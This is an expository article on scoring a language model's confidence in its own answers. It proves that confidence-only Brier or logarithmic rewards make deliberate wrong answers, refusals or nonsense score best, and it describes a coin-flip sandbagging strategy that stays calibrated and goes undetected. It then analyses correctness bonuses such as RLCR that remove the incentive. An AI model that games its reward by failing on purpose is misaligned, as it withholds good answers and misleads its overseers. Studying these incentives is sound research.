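# Scoring a language model's confidence in an answer it chose itself

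## What is scored when a model rates its own answer

Because language models get some answers wrong, developers often ask them to give the probability that an answer is correct. For example, low confidence in a clinical diagnosis could send the case to a physician for a closer look (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*). Researchers also score the probability against whether the answer is correct, both to compare models and to train them, using the score as a reward.

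There are two ways to ask a model how a soccer match will end. One is to ask for an answer and a confidence in it, and the model might reply "home win, 0.7". In this answer-and-confidence format, the model chooses one answer and states the probability, between 0 and 1, that it is correct. The other way is to ask for a full distribution, which gives a probability for every candidate and sums to 1, such as 0.7 for a home win, 0.2 for a draw and 0.1 for an away win.

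Both formats are in use. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports on seven language models that gave full probability distributions for 104 real matches. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to write one answer and then one number for their confidence in it. The two formats behave differently under a score because the score is about a different event in each, even though the short reply looks like an abridged version of the full distribution.

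### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. For a yes-or-no event such as "the home team wins", $q$ is the stated probability and $y$ is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, $(q-y)^2$. A forecaster who states 0.7 gets $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the home team wins and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. The score measures error, so lower is better, and its negative can be used as a reward.

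The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: $\ln q$ if the event happens, $\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. Here higher is better and 0 is perfect. The same forecaster gets −0.36 or −1.20. The score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who states 1 and turns out to be wrong scores minus infinity. (In practice people cut it off somewhere. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that make forecasts, treats every probability as at least 0.001, which stops the score at about −6.9.)

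A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Both rules above are strictly proper. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the event really has probability $p$, the expected score for stating $q$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. Only the first term depends on $q$, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at $q=p$. With $p=0.7$, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 0.9 gives 0.25. For the logarithmic score, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, differentiate the expected score $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$ with respect to $q$. The derivative is zero only at $q=p$, which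 is the maximum because the second derivative is negative.

Many reasonable-looking scoring rules fail to make honesty the single best strategy. Suppose a forecaster who reports probability $q$ scores $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.58 on average and reporting 1 scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) rejects the analogous rule for continuous quantities for the same reason. It also describes a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, which gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely happens and 0 otherwise. No report has a better expected score than the honest one under this rule, but a forecaster who favors the home team can report 0.7 or 0.99 and get the same score.

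The idea of a proper scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952.

With several candidates the formulas barely change. The logarithmic score is still the logarithm of the probability given to the candidate that came true. The Brier score becomes a sum over all candidates,

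$$\sum_j (p_j - y_j)^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability stated for candidate $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the candidate that came true and 0 for the others. If the home team wins, the forecast 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 scores $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$. Both versions remain strictly proper. The table scores the two replies to the soccer question under each possible result.

| Result | Brier, "home win, 0.7" | Brier, full distribution | Logarithmic, "home win, 0.7" | Logarithmic, full distribution |
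|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Draw | 0.49 | 1.14 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Away win | 0.49 | 1.34 | −1.20 | −2.30 |

When a model answers only "home win" and states its confidence, it gets the same score whether the match ends in a draw or an away win, because either result makes the answer wrong. A full distribution over the three results scores worse after an away win if it gave that result less probability than a draw.

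The summed Brier score runs from 0 to 2. *Forecast-Dojo* uses this scale, on which a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over $K$ outcomes scores $1 - 1/K$, or 0.67 for three. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) divides the sum by the number of outcomes, so the same three-outcome forecast scores 0.22. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a mean Brier score of 0.497, against 0.498 for bookmakers' closing odds. A score of 0.497 is respectable on the summed scale but would be far worse than an even spread on the averaged one.

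### Which event the score is about

All of this takes the event as given. The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues introduces scoring rules with people who bet on whether it will rain tomorrow. Each bettor picks a number but cannot affect the weather. A few pages later, the textbook applies the same rules to whether a model's own prediction is correct. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, likewise defines the outcome as 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it does not.

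When a model gives a full distribution over the results of a soccer match, scoring works as it does for a rain forecast. The question fixes three possible events, one of which will happen, and the model's reply doesn't change what is being scored. When the model instead gives one answer and its confidence in that answer, the answer determines the event being scored. "My answer is correct" means that the home team wins if the model answers "home win", and that the match is drawn if it answers "draw". Damani and colleagues mark this dependence with a subscript, writing the probability of being correct as $p_y$, where $y$ is the answer.

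The score depends only on whether the answer is right and on the model's stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe the whole format with two functions of the stated confidence $q$, one for the reward when the answer is right and one for when it is wrong. For the Brier score, these are $-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$. At a given confidence, a right answer that was hard to reach gets the same reward as a trivial one, and a near miss gets the same reward as gibberish.

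Older machine-learning systems mostly avoided a mismatch between answer and confidence because they took both from the same set of probabilities. A typical image classifier computes a probability for every category, gives the most probable category as its answer, and uses that category's probability as its confidence. A language model writes its answer and its confidence as separate pieces of text, and nothing in the format ensures that the answer is the model's most likely candidate.

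Scores are hard to compare between models that rate their own answers. Gneiting and Raftery warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Even if two models receive the same thousand questions, the scores for their stated confidence refer to different events wherever their answers differ, and one model may have picked events that are easier to predict.

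Asking a model to rate an answer it chose itself raises two questions that do not come up in forecasting rain. Does a proper rule still make honest confidence the best policy when the model has chosen the event? And does the rule make the most likely answer the best one to give? Tan and colleagues treat these as separate requirements, which they call "Proper Scoring" and "Best Effort". They are right to separate them, because properness compares only different reports about one event, and a proper rule can give a bad answer a better score than a good one.

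A problem related to the second question came up in forecasting well before language models. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and several forecasters who each had to give a single figure for the next day. One knew how the simulation worked and always gave the true mean. Another gave 0.05 every day. The second forecaster had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which was well below the mean in this simulation. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring formula in advance, or telling them which figure to report and scoring it with a formula that rewards that figure. A prompt that asks a model for "the final answer" presumably means the most likely one, so it is worth checking that the score rewards the most likely answer too.

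### Calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are sorted by stated confidence into groups, often ten, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

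Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives a confidence of 0.9 on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It gives 0.5 on the other 40 and gets 20 right, which is 50%. Its overall accuracy is 65%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

If the model gives the same answers but states a confidence of 0.65, its overall accuracy, every time, the ECE drops to zero. The model is then perfectly calibrated by definition, but its stated confidences are useless because they no longer separate the better answers from the worse ones. Mucsányi and colleagues describe this trick and point out that it requires knowing only the overall accuracy, not which answers are right. A model that got every question wrong and always stated 0 would also be perfectly calibrated.

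The Brier score, unlike ECE, can distinguish a model that states the same confidence for every answer from one that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models get the same 65 of 100 answers right. One states 0.65 every time, and the other states 1 on the right answers and 0 on the rest. Both have an ECE of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.23 and the second has a Brier score of 0. However, the Brier score is harder to interpret, because it combines calibration with how well the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, and in the answer-and-confidence format it also depends on which answers the model chose to give.

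### Why researchers ask for one answer and one number

If a question comes with a list of candidate answers, the model can give a probability for each one, and the event being scored no longer depends on which answer the model chooses. Most questions have no such list. A soccer match has three possible results, but nobody could list beforehand the possible answers to a mathematics problem or a question about an obscure historical figure. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution over many possible answers is sometimes more useful, but consider it generally impractical when there are very many possible answers or the model has to reason at length to reach each one.

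Wang and colleagues get around this by having the model list the candidates itself and add a "None of the above" entry for the remaining probability. The probabilities then sum to 1, but what "None of the above" covers depends on which candidates the model listed, so the model again helps define the event. A looser option is a top list, which gives the $k$ most likely answers with a probability for each and leaves the rest unspecified. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows one for an underweight patient who has a fever and coughs up blood: tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30, bronchitis 0.30. Without a rule about the total, the probabilities in a top list can add up to more than 1, and Wang and colleagues give an example in which two guesses total 110%. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) tests the single number, the top list and the distribution. It argues for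 the longer formats on the grounds that a model stating a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers, whereas a model giving a distribution has to divide the probability between that answer and its rivals.

The other reason is that the grader only marks a given answer right or wrong. Damani and colleagues use exact text match on one dataset, a program that compares mathematical expressions on others, and elsewhere a second language model that replies "YES" or "NO". Such a verdict is enough for the yes-or-no Brier score. The version for several candidates requires knowing which candidate was true, so it can't be computed from a verdict on the submitted answer alone. If the grader marks "home win" wrong, for example, we can't tell whether to credit the 0.2 on a draw or the 0.1 on an away win. A researcher who has the correct answer on file can run the grader on every candidate,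 though this takes more computation.

### A model with three candidates

A small example is enough to test any reward of this kind. A question has three candidate answers, A, B and C, exactly one of which is right. A model believes that A has probability 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. ("Believes" is shorthand. As Damani and colleagues note, an answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, and the probabilities describe the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computing power.) The model can also write nonsense, such as a random string of letters, which is certain to be wrong.

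Suppose a model's honest full distribution over answers A, B and C is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the answer-and-confidence format, the model has four honest replies: A with confidence 0.6, B with 0.3, C with 0.1, and a nonsense answer with 0. The person asking wants the first. Whether that reply also has the highest expected reward depends on the scoring rule and on how much, if anything, the reward adds for a correct answer.

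## Proof that honest confidence does not ensure the best answer

Suppose the model has already written "A" and only the number is left to choose. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, stating $q$ earns on average

$$p\,f(q) + (1-p)\,g(q).$$

The same expression gives the expected score of a weather forecaster who states $q$ for rain that has probability $p$. By definition, a proper rule makes it largest at $q=p$. This proves the result for every proper rule, because the definition of properness doesn't depend on where the event came from. Damani and colleagues prove the result in this form. Their version also allows a correctness reward for right answers, which doesn't affect the result because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni,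 Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) proves the logarithmic case.

If the model gives answer A, which has probability 0.6 of being correct, its expected Brier score is 0.24 if it states a confidence of 0.6, 0.33 if it states 0.9, and 0.60 if it states 0. The model therefore gains nothing by giving A and stating a confidence of 0. It can benefit from stating a low confidence only if it chooses an answer that is unlikely to be correct.

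The proof holds the answer fixed while the confidence varies. McCarthy stated a similar assumption in 1956, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. A model can't influence a soccer match, but it does choose which event its confidence refers to, and that is enough to prevent honest confidence from ensuring the best answer.

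### What an honest report is worth

Now let the model choose the answer too. Whatever answer it gives, the best confidence to state is that answer's true probability. Choosing an answer therefore comes down to choosing a value of $p$ from those on offer and collecting the expected reward for an honest report at that $p$:

$$G(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p).$$

The model's best reply is the answer with the largest honest-report value $G(p)$, while the person asking wants the answer with the largest $p$. These are sure to be the same answer only if $G$ increases with $p$. A reward with this property has a best-answer incentive.

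The Brier score alone doesn't have it. The expected score for stating $q$ is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, and honesty removes the first term. With the sign reversed to make a reward,

$$G(p) = -p(1-p).$$

The expected score is 0 at $p=0$ and $p=1$, and negative in between. Its slope is $2p-1$, so it falls to its lowest value, −0.25, at $p=\tfrac12$ and then rises. An answer that is 90% likely to be right has the same expected score, −0.09, as one that is 90% likely to be wrong.

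Tan and colleagues derive a formula for the slope that makes the reason easier to see. Differentiating $G$ gives

$$G'(p) = f(p) - g(p) + \big[\,p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p)\,\big].$$

The bracket is zero because $q=p$ maximizes the expected reward, so the derivative with respect to $q$ is zero there. This leaves $f(p)-g(p)$, the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong at the same stated confidence. Under the Brier score, a model that states a confidence of 0.3 gets −0.49 if its answer is right and −0.09 if it is wrong. A wrong answer earns more than a right one at every stated confidence below one half.

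### The three-candidate question under a confidence-only score

In the example with candidates A (0.6), B (0.3) and C (0.1), an honest reply has an expected Brier score of 0.24 for A, 0.21 for B, 0.09 for C and 0 for nonsense. Lower scores are better, so nonsense gets the best score even though it is the worst answer.

In fact the whole order is backwards, and other numbers would have given the same result. Take two answers with probabilities $p > p'$. The difference between their expected Brier scores is

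$$p(1-p) - p'(1-p') = (p-p')(1-p-p').$$

The likelier answer therefore has the worse score whenever $p+p'$ is less than 1. If only one candidate can be right, the two probabilities never add up to more than 1, so the likelier answer never comes out ahead. The best it can do is tie, when the two candidates share all the probability between them. That happens on a yes-or-no question. "Yes, 0.8" and "no, 0.2" are the same forecast in different words, and they get the same score whatever happens. A model restricted to those two replies would have no reason to prefer the bad one, although nonsense would still beat both. (Some questions have several right answers, such as "name a river in France". There $p+p'$ can exceed 1, and the likelier answer can win.)

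A model gains less from answering with nonsense when it is nearly sure of its best answer. Suppose A has probability 0.95, B 0.04 and C 0.01. The expected Brier scores are 0.0475, 0.0384 and 0.0099. Nonsense still scores best, at 0, but its margin over A is less than 0.05, down from 0.24 in the previous example. The margin is always $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the best answer is correct, so the incentive to answer with nonsense is greatest when $p$ is 0.5 and almost disappears on easy questions, where $p$ is close to 1. Small grading errors also matter more on easy questions. With A at 0.95, nonsense scores better than A only if the chance that the grader accepts it by mistake is below 5%.

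The logarithmic score has the same defect. Its honest-report value is

$$G(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0 at both ends and −0.69 at one half. This is the negative of the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, divides the probability given to what happened by $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$. Its honest-report value is $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$, which is 1 at both ends and 0.71 in the middle.

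| Probability that the answer is correct | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (higher is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (a nearly sure model) | 0.0475 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 (A) | 0.24 | −0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 (B) | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 (C) | 0.09 | −0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0 (nonsense) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The winning reply can be a plain "I don't know", because a grader that only marks answers right or wrong treats it the same way as a random string of letters. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model answering wrongly on purpose because a low, accurate confidence then earns a higher score, and they include refusals to answer if the grader counts them as wrong. A refusal is less misleading than a made-up answer, but the person asking still never sees the answer the model had, which in the example had a 60% chance of being right.

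### Why every proper rule gives a convex curve

The same defect in three rules suggests a common cause, which appears in a short proof by Gneiting and Raftery. If the report is fixed at, say, 0.7 while the true probability $p$ varies, the expected reward is a straight line in $p$. For the Brier score, this line runs from −0.49 at $p=0$ to −0.09 at $p=1$. Each report has its own line. Because the rule is proper, the honest report has the highest line at each $p$. At $p=0.7$, for example, the line for a report of 0.7 has height −0.21 and the line for 0.6 has height −0.22. The expected reward for honest reporting therefore follows the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, which means that a straight line drawn between two points on it never passes below it.

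The converse is also true. Given any convex curve on the interval from 0 to 1, one can build a proper rule by drawing the tangent at the stated confidence $q$. The tangent's height at $p=1$ is the reward for being right, and its height at $p=0$ is the reward for being wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this may be the best way to think about proper rules, and calls it the Savage representation after the mathematician Leonard Savage. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the result to Savage in 1971 and McCarthy in 1956. (They write scores as losses, so their curve is concave.) Picking a proper rule thus amounts to picking a convex curve, so no proper rule can have a curve with a hump in the middle.

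A convex curve lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints. An honest report at $p=0$ earns $g(0)$ and one at $p=1$ earns $f(1)$, so

$$G(p) \le (1-p)\,g(0) + p\,f(1).$$

If a wrong answer with confidence 0 scores at least as high as a right answer with confidence 1, the right-hand side is never more than $g(0)$, so no answer has a higher expected score than a nonsense answer given with confidence 0. The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores all meet this condition, since each gives its perfect score to both replies. Convexity alone does not imply this result, because a convex curve can also rise all the way from 0 to 1. The Brier curve does so if a large enough reward for correctness is added to the score.

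In weather forecasting the same U shape is an advantage. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50% expects a Brier reward of −0.25. If looking at the radar will move that estimate to either 90% or 10%, the expected reward rises to −0.09. The rule therefore rewards gathering information, and Gneiting and Raftery list careful assessment, alongside honesty, among the things scoring rules are meant to encourage. A weather forecaster can reach the high ends of the curve only by learning something, but a model that picks its own answer can also reach them by picking an answer to which it already assigns a probability near zero.

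### Failing on purpose without a worse candidate

On many questions the model has no list of worse candidates to pick from. It may have worked out one solution to a mathematics problem, with no runner-up. Tan and colleagues show that it doesn't need one. Let $c$ be the probability that the model's best effort is correct, and let $p$ be a lower probability with a higher honest-report value. The model makes its best effort with probability $p/c$, writes nonsense otherwise, and states $p$ in either case. Its overall chance of being right is

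$$\frac{p}{c}\cdot c + \Big(1-\frac{p}{c}\Big)\cdot 0 = p.$$

The stated confidence is therefore accurate, and the expected reward is $G(p)$, which is higher than the $G(c)$ expected from an honest best effort.

Suppose the model's best answer, A, has a 0.6 chance of being right, but the model aims for a 0.3 chance. It flips a coin, gives A on heads and nonsense on tails, and states a confidence of 0.3 either way. Its expected Brier score is 0.33 on heads and 0.09 on tails, for an average of 0.21. An answer B with a 0.3 chance of being right would get the same score, so the model can get 0.21 even if no such answer exists. If the model gives A only one time in ten and states 0.06, the average falls below 0.06.

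A model that can detect when it has written nonsense could lower its average penalty further, to 0.12, by stating 0 on tails and 0.6 on heads. Writing nonsense every time and stating 0 would lower it to 0. The construction shows that a model that can fail at will can reach any accuracy below its best on any question.

Measuring calibration would also reveal little in this example. Over a thousand such questions, the coin-flipping model states 0.3 every time and is right about 300 times, so its expected calibration error is close to zero. Someone who saw only its stated confidences and which answers were right could not tell it from an honest model that can manage no better than 30%. Someone reading the answers would notice the gibberish, but might not notice the failure if the wrong answers were plausible. Tan and colleagues warn that when rewards favor failure on only some questions, overall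 accuracy may still rise during training, so nobody has a reason to look for the problem.

### What stays true and what fails

Let $p_y$ again be the probability that answer $y$ is correct, and let the model's reply be $(y, q)$, where $q$ is its stated confidence. Under a strictly proper confidence score, the expected reward for each answer $y$ has a single maximum at $q = p_y$. Every reply with the highest possible expected reward therefore contains an honest confidence. But the person asking wants the most likely answer with its true probability, and that reply need not have the highest expected reward. A score can thus be strictly proper for the confidence given the answer without being proper for the pair. For example, if the model can also answer with nonsense, the reply the person wants maximizes the expected Brier or logarithmic score alone only when the model is certain of its answer.

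Claims about such scores are therefore easy to misread. Bani-Harouni and colleagues write that the optimal policy under their logarithmic reward is perfectly calibrated. That is correct, but a model that writes nonsense with confidence 0 every time is also perfectly calibrated, since its confidence is accurate even though its answers are useless. The paper's training method rules out that outcome by other means.

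Performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it is about, is a harder version of the problem. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) lets a stated probability change the true probability of the event, and finds that proper rules can then reward an expert for manipulating the world. Honesty is also difficult to define in this setting. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest forecast as a fixed point, a probability the expert still believes after announcing it. The paper shows that if the forecast has a bounded influence on a yes-or-no event, some scoring rules make the best report come arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

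In the answer-and-confidence format, once the model has given its answer, stating a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.6 doesn't make that answer any less likely to be right. Reporting confidence honestly therefore still gives the best expected score for that answer.

A closer parallel is a forecaster who gives a separate forecast for each action a decision maker might take. These forecasts don't change what follows from a given action, but they can change which action is taken. Boeken and colleagues prove that even then, ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to produce correct forecasts. The forecaster may have to misstate a probability to steer the decision maker toward an action with a predictable outcome. A model that chooses its own answer doesn't have to do this, because it can directly choose an answer whose correctness it can predict.

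### Writing the answer before the confidence

A model usually writes its answer before stating its confidence in it. The event being scored is already settled by then, so one could argue that properness is enough.

Once the model has written an answer $y$, honest confidence earns the best expected score, $G(p_y)$, but training on that score still affects which answer the model learns to give. When reinforcement learning rewards the complete output, it makes highly rewarded outputs more likely as a whole, including their answers. The models that Damani and colleagues trained write their reasoning, then the answer, then an analysis of their uncertainty, and finally the confidence. When a Brier-only reward covered the full output, accuracy still fell to zero, even though that run started from a model already trained to answer correctly.

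It helps to keep the confidence score from influencing the answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues do this by splitting each training example into two steps. The model first generates an answer. It then receives the question and that answer as a fixed input and generates only its confidence, and the reward applies only to that second output. The model can no longer change the answer's probability of being correct, so the fixed-answer proof applies in full. Damani and colleagues get a similar effect by leaving the reasoning and the answer out of the training loss. Accuracy was then 62.0%, compared with 63.0% for the model they started from.

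Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also train the answer and the confidence separately. One reward trains the reasoning and the answer, another trains the confidence, and a mask stops each reward from affecting the other part of the text. Their argument is about the direction of learning, while the proofs above are about which reply is best. Suppose a model is overconfident on average, and its more confident solutions are also more often right. Training can lower its average confidence by attaching smaller numbers to the same solutions, or by producing fewer of the high-confidence solutions. The second change reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the steepest direction for improving calibration has a negative inner product with the steepest direction for improving accuracy, so a small step in either direction makes the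 other measure worse. This conflict could slow training even under a reward whose best reply is the right one. Separating the rewards protects only the answer. Honest confidence still requires a proper scoring rule, and Tan and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues' reward for confidence isn't one.

So the reply works when the separation is real. But the confidence score then can't make the answers better either, so any improvement in accuracy has to come from another reward. The same network also writes both the answer and the confidence, so training it to state better numbers may still change its answers. No reward favors wrong answers in that case, so a drift toward nonsense is much less of a concern.

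Selecting between versions of a model is a bigger gap. A developer might train ten versions, keep answers and confidences strictly separate in each, and then release the version with the lowest mean Brier score. The score would then influence the answers through the choice of version. If one version is right 60% of the time and always states 0.6, its mean Brier score is 0.24. A version that is right 10% of the time and always states 0.1 scores 0.09, so the developer would release the less accurate version.

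## Proofs of which rewards favor both the best answer and honest confidence

Adding a reward for correctness can reverse that choice. If the developer ranks the versions by accuracy minus mean Brier score, the version that is right 60% of the time scores 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, and the version that is right 10% of the time scores 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. The size of the reward needed depends on the scoring rule, and for some rules no reward is large enough.

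### How large the correctness reward must be

Let $L$ be the correctness reward. Let $S(q,1)$ be the penalty that a proper scoring rule gives to a stated confidence $q$ when the answer is right, and $S(q,0)$ the penalty when it is wrong. A right answer then earns $f(q) = L - S(q,1)$ and a wrong one earns $g(q) = -S(q,0)$. Damani and colleagues prove that a likelier answer never has a lower honest-report value exactly when

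$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le L \quad\text{for every } p.$$

This is the same as $f(p) \ge g(p)$: at no stated confidence may a wrong answer earn more than a right one.

The condition follows from the slope of the honest-report value, which is $f(p)-g(p)$. (The last lines of the printed proof contain sign errors, but the condition is correct.) If a wrong answer earns more than a right one at some confidence $p$, the slope is negative there and, because the curve is convex, at every lower probability too. Every answer less likely to be correct, including nonsense, then has a higher expected reward than an answer with probability $p$ of being correct.

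To confirm that a proper rule favors the best answer, it is enough to compare its rewards at zero confidence. Tan and colleagues show that under any proper rule, the reward for a right answer never falls as stated confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises. How much more a right answer earns than a wrong one is therefore smallest at zero confidence. If the right answer earns at least as much there, the best-answer incentive holds at every confidence level. With the Brier score, the rewards for right and wrong answers at zero confidence are $L-1$ and 0, so $L$ must be at least 1.

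### RLCR

RLCR, the training method of Damani and colleagues, uses exactly $L=1$. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q-q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The gap is $2q$, which is never negative, and the honest-report value is

$$G(p) = p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

In the example with candidates A (0.6), B (0.3) and C (0.1), the honest replies now have expected rewards of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and nonsense has an expected reward of 0. The reply the person wants, A with confidence 0.6, therefore has the highest expected reward. Failing on purpose no longer helps either, since a model that flips a coin between A and nonsense and states 0.3 either way has an expected reward of 0.09.

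Because 1 is the smallest correctness reward that works with the Brier score, the incentive is weak on hard questions. Raising an answer's chance of being right, $p$, from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 0.0875. Under RLVR, which rewards only correctness, either improvement adds 0.05. On a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, an honest attempt earns an expected reward only 0.0025 higher than nonsense does, so a small penalty for long outputs could make giving up the better choice. A larger correctness reward $L$ would strengthen the incentive on hard questions, because the expected reward with honest confidence is $Lp - p(1-p)$, which has slope $L-1$ at $p = 0$. Honest confidence would still be the best report.

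The theorem also assumes that the model learns nothing more about an answer after choosing it. The models trained by Damani and colleagues write an analysis between the answer and the confidence, which might reveal more about whether the answer is right. Suppose answer X has a 0.4 chance of being right and the analysis will settle whether it is, while answer Y has a 0.6 chance and the analysis will reveal nothing. A model that gives X can then correctly state a confidence of 1 or 0, so its expected reward is $0.4\times1 + 0.6\times0 = 0.4$. A model that gives Y has an expected reward of 0.36. RLCR thus favors the less likely answer, because its reward curve is convex and the expected reward therefore rises when the analysis reveals more about the answer.

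This can happen only if the model has to commit to an answer before checking it. A model that checks X first can give X if it passes and another answer if it doesn't. A larger correctness reward also helps. With $L=2$, X is worth 0.80 and Y is worth 0.96.

### When the score for confidence outweighs correctness

The abstract of Damani and colleagues' paper extends their result to any "bounded, proper scoring rule". A bounded rule does guarantee that some finite correctness reward is large enough, but a reward of 1 may not be. Suppose a developer keeps $L=1$ and doubles the Brier term. Then

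$$G(p) = p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Nonsense is worth 0, so a model that is less than 50% sure of its best answer does better to give up.

A programmer could easily double the term by accident. Treating "right" and "wrong" as two candidates and summing the squared errors over both gives $2(q-y)^2$, twice the yes-or-no Brier score. Both versions are called the "Brier score".

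Under the doubled reward, the honest-report value falls until $p=0.25$ and then rises, but it doesn't get back to zero until $p=0.5$. A model whose best answer has probability 0.4 would gain by improving it a little and lose by making it a little worse, but it would do best by writing nonsense. So even when a reward is proven to rise with $p$ above some level, a model may still do better by writing nonsense than by giving an answer just above that level.

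The logarithmic score is worse. With a correctness reward of 1, the honest-report value is

$$G(p) = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This gives −0.07, −0.31 and −0.23 for A, B and C, so a nonsense answer scores highest, at 0. Tan and colleagues put the break-even point at about 0.648. A model that maximizes this reward would attempt a question only when it is at least 65% sure of its answer.

Raising $L$ reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by $L + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which goes to minus infinity as $q$ approaches zero. Even with $L=5$, a model gains by giving up when its best answer has less than about a 1.8% chance of being right.

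One repair is to shrink the logarithmic term and clip the confidence. The developer multiplies the logarithmic score by a weight $k$ and treats every stated confidence as lying between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. With $L=1$, the gap at the lowest confidence is $1 + k\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$, which stays at or above zero as long as

$$k \le \frac{1}{\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

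If an answer's probability $p$ of being correct is below $\varepsilon$, the model does best by reporting $\varepsilon$. Its expected reward is then $p\,f(\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,g(\varepsilon)$, a straight line that doesn't fall as $p$ rises. Clipping thus replaces the falling part of the curve with this line. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weight can be as high as 0.22.

The repair needs both steps. Clipping a logarithmic score without shrinking it would rule out every confidence below 0.27, and shrinking the score without clipping it still leaves a dip near zero. The repair can make the reported confidence too high, but by at most $\varepsilon$.

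Tan and colleagues tried a weight of $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19. The lowest confidence their models could state was 1/202, just above the point where the gap reaches zero, and accuracy stayed close to that of models trained on correctness alone. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a reward that gives a right answer between 0 and 1, depending on confidence, and a wrong one between 0 and −1. Multiplying out their formula gives the clipped logarithmic reward with the largest weight allowed, plus a constant.

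The table gives the expected reward for each honest reply in the example. In the last row, the nonsense answer has the lowest allowed confidence, 0.01.

| Reward | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) | Nonsense | Giving up pays if the best answer's probability is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term alone | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | never |
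| Correctness and doubled Brier | 0.12 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |
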